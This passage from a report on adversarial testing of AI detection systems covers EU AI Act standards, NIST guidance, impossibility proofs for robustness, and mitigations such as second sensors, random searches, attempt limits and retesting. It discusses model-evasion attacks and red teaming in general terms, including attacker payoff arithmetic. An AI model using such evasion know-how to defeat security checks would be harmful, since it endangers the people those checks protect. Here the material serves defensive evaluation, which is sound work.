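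The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard will gain legal weight only if the Commission finds that it reflects the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities will then presume that a supplier who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Suppliers can choose another way to comply but have to justify it themselves.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change from what is typical or expected. This definition fits altered pixels better than a wig or a piece of printed metal. The draft's broader definition of model evasion covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Testers should use the broader definition, or they may leave out the attacks that are easiest to carry out at a real checkpoint.

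Assessors could also accept too little evidence. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) collects methods for checking compliance with Article 15, including stress tests, drift detection and red teaming. The method it gives for red teaming is to examine whether adversarial testing takes place. The assessor should also ask how often the attacks worked and what the supplier did in response.

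In the United States, the main reference is NIST AI 100-2, a guide to attacks on AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology updated in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities and by the stage at which they happen, and discusses the limits of known defences. Testers can use it to check that they haven't left a type of attack out of their threat model. Following the guide is voluntary, and it sets no pass mark.

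US defence rules are stricter for weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt and take practical countermeasures. The defence research agency DARPA funded Armory, public software for comparing attacks and defences, through its GARD programme. Its later SABER programme aims to set up a red team for AI on the battlefield. Such programmes rarely publish how well a particular military system withstood attacks, so civilian buyers can learn more from their methods than from their results.

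### Whether the law asks for the impossible

Some mathematicians think regulators are asking for something nobody can deliver. Higham (2023) states this objection mathematically in *Can We Rely on AI?*.

Researchers have proved that any way of training a network of fixed design must leave some examples on which the network is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning extremely sensitive to small changes. Other proofs show that, under certain assumptions about the data and the classifier, adversarial examples must exist when images have enough pixels. Higham concludes that goals such as robustness are, in a well-defined sense, mathematically unachievable.

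The proofs about large images rely on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. In a cube with sides of length 1 and 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a small colour photograph, 99.8% of the volume is within 0.001 of the surface. If the images a model classifies as "harmless" fill a region like that, a tiny change to almost any of them could change the model's answer.

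Higham also describes how to avoid these results by breaking one of their assumptions. For instance, real images may vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and designers may be able to reduce the number of dimensions a network uses.

The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* applies the objection to the AI Act and, taking the word "resilient" at face value, concludes that the Act sets an "impossibly high bar". On that reading, the objection is strong, because no known method makes a useful image model resist every small change. But Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level and measures suited to the risks, and the draft standard states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. The proofs also concern models, whereas the law covers whole systems, which can include a second sensor or a guard.

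Security engineers usually aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Let V be what the attacker gains from a success, P what a failure costs them and q the chance of success. Leaving aside preparation, an attack pays on average when

qV > (1 − q)P, or q > P/(V + P).

If a smuggler would earn $50,000 and counts prison as a loss of $500,000, an attack is worth trying only if it works more than about 91% of the time. If a fraudster would earn $500 by getting past a bank's online face check and loses $1 by failing, a success rate of about 0.2% is enough. The same imperfect model may therefore be adequate at an airport but useless online. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who will accept any consequence, such as a terrorist who expects to die.

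This answers the claim that the law requires the impossible, but it leaves suppliers a lot of room to decide what is "appropriate". The draft standard even lets them replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if they justify the change in their documents. Much will depend on how strict the final acceptance criteria are.

### Choosing what to do after a poor result

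If a system does badly in testing, the operator should compare it with whatever it would replace. A scanner that misses 30% of the bags in an adversarial test may still be better than a tired officer, but it is a bad replacement for a hand search that misses 5%.

**Not using the system** is the right choice if the system adds too little protection to justify its cost. An operator can find ordinary errors cheaply by running the system alongside existing checks for a few weeks without acting on its alarms. A Pennsylvania high school that had agreed to help train a weapons detector switched it off after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

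A second sensor helps most if the same trick doesn't fool both. Suppose an attack gets past the scanner 40% of the time and a different kind of sensor 10% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both 4% of the time. If the sensor fails only on bags that also fool the scanner, the attack gets past both 10% of the time. Testers have to send the same attacked bags through both to find out which figure is closer to the truth. A second sensor also adds false alarms. If the scanner stops 2% of harmless bags and the sensor 3%, an airport with 20,000 bags a day goes from 400 needless searches to nearly 1,000.

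A human check of each alert can prevent needless searches, but only if everyone acts on its result. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an October 2025 incident outside a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county used Omnilert's software to look for guns in footage from more than 7,000 cameras, and Omnilert's staff reviewed alerts before passing them on. The software allegedly mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. The students say that police held them at gunpoint and handcuffed them, even though the alert had already been cancelled. With 7,000 cameras, even one false alert per camera per year would mean about 19 a day, so a test should follow some false alerts all the way to the people who respond.

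Staff can catch items the scanner misses by searching some bags at random, whatever the scanner reports. If they search 5% of bags thoroughly, a smuggler who can always fool the scanner still has a 64% chance of being caught at least once in 20 trips.

Limiting attempts suits online systems. If a face check locks an account after five failures, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 5% chance of getting in. An attacker who can try 40 accounts gets 200 attempts and an 87% chance of getting into at least one, so the operator also has to limit attempts by device or payment method. These limits don't stop an attacker from practising on a copy of the model.

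Restricting how a system is used can remove most of what an attacker stands to gain. An airport might let the scanner add searches but never cancel one that staff would otherwise have carried out. A smuggler who fools the scanner is then no better off than before the airport bought it, as long as officers don't become less careful because they trust it. A bank could accept a face check for viewing a balance but ask for more proof before a large transfer. With these restrictions, the operator saves less time and money.

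### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a system at one setting. When the New York school raised its scanner's sensitivity, any detection and false alarm rates measured before that were out of date. An operator should arrange a new test when:

- the supplier changes the model, its training data or the alarm threshold
- the operator installs a different sensor, moves it or gives staff new instructions
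- the model leaks, or attackers can buy the product
- researchers publish an attack on a similar system, or new tools make a known one much cheaper
- alarm rates change and nobody can explain why
- a fixed period, such as a year, has passed

After a routine update, rerunning the stored attacks may be enough without a full test, though someone still has to look for new attacks from time to time.

Between tests, the operator needs records of what the system did. In October 2026, a student brought a gun into a high school in Kalamazoo, Michigan. Symonds (2026) reported in *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm* that the school district said the detectors hadn't gone off, but the student said they had. If the detectors didn't go off, the school needs to test them, and if they did, it needs to find out why nobody acted. A log of when each alarm sounded and what staff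 did next would help settle such a dispute.

Real attacks are too rare for an operator to estimate the miss rate from them. Staff can send in a few test bags each week without telling the screeners. Some X-ray machines can also insert pictures of weapons into the images screeners see, which costs less and keeps the screeners alert. But an inserted picture bypasses the scanner's sensor, so the operator still needs physical test bags to check that the equipment and the detection software work.
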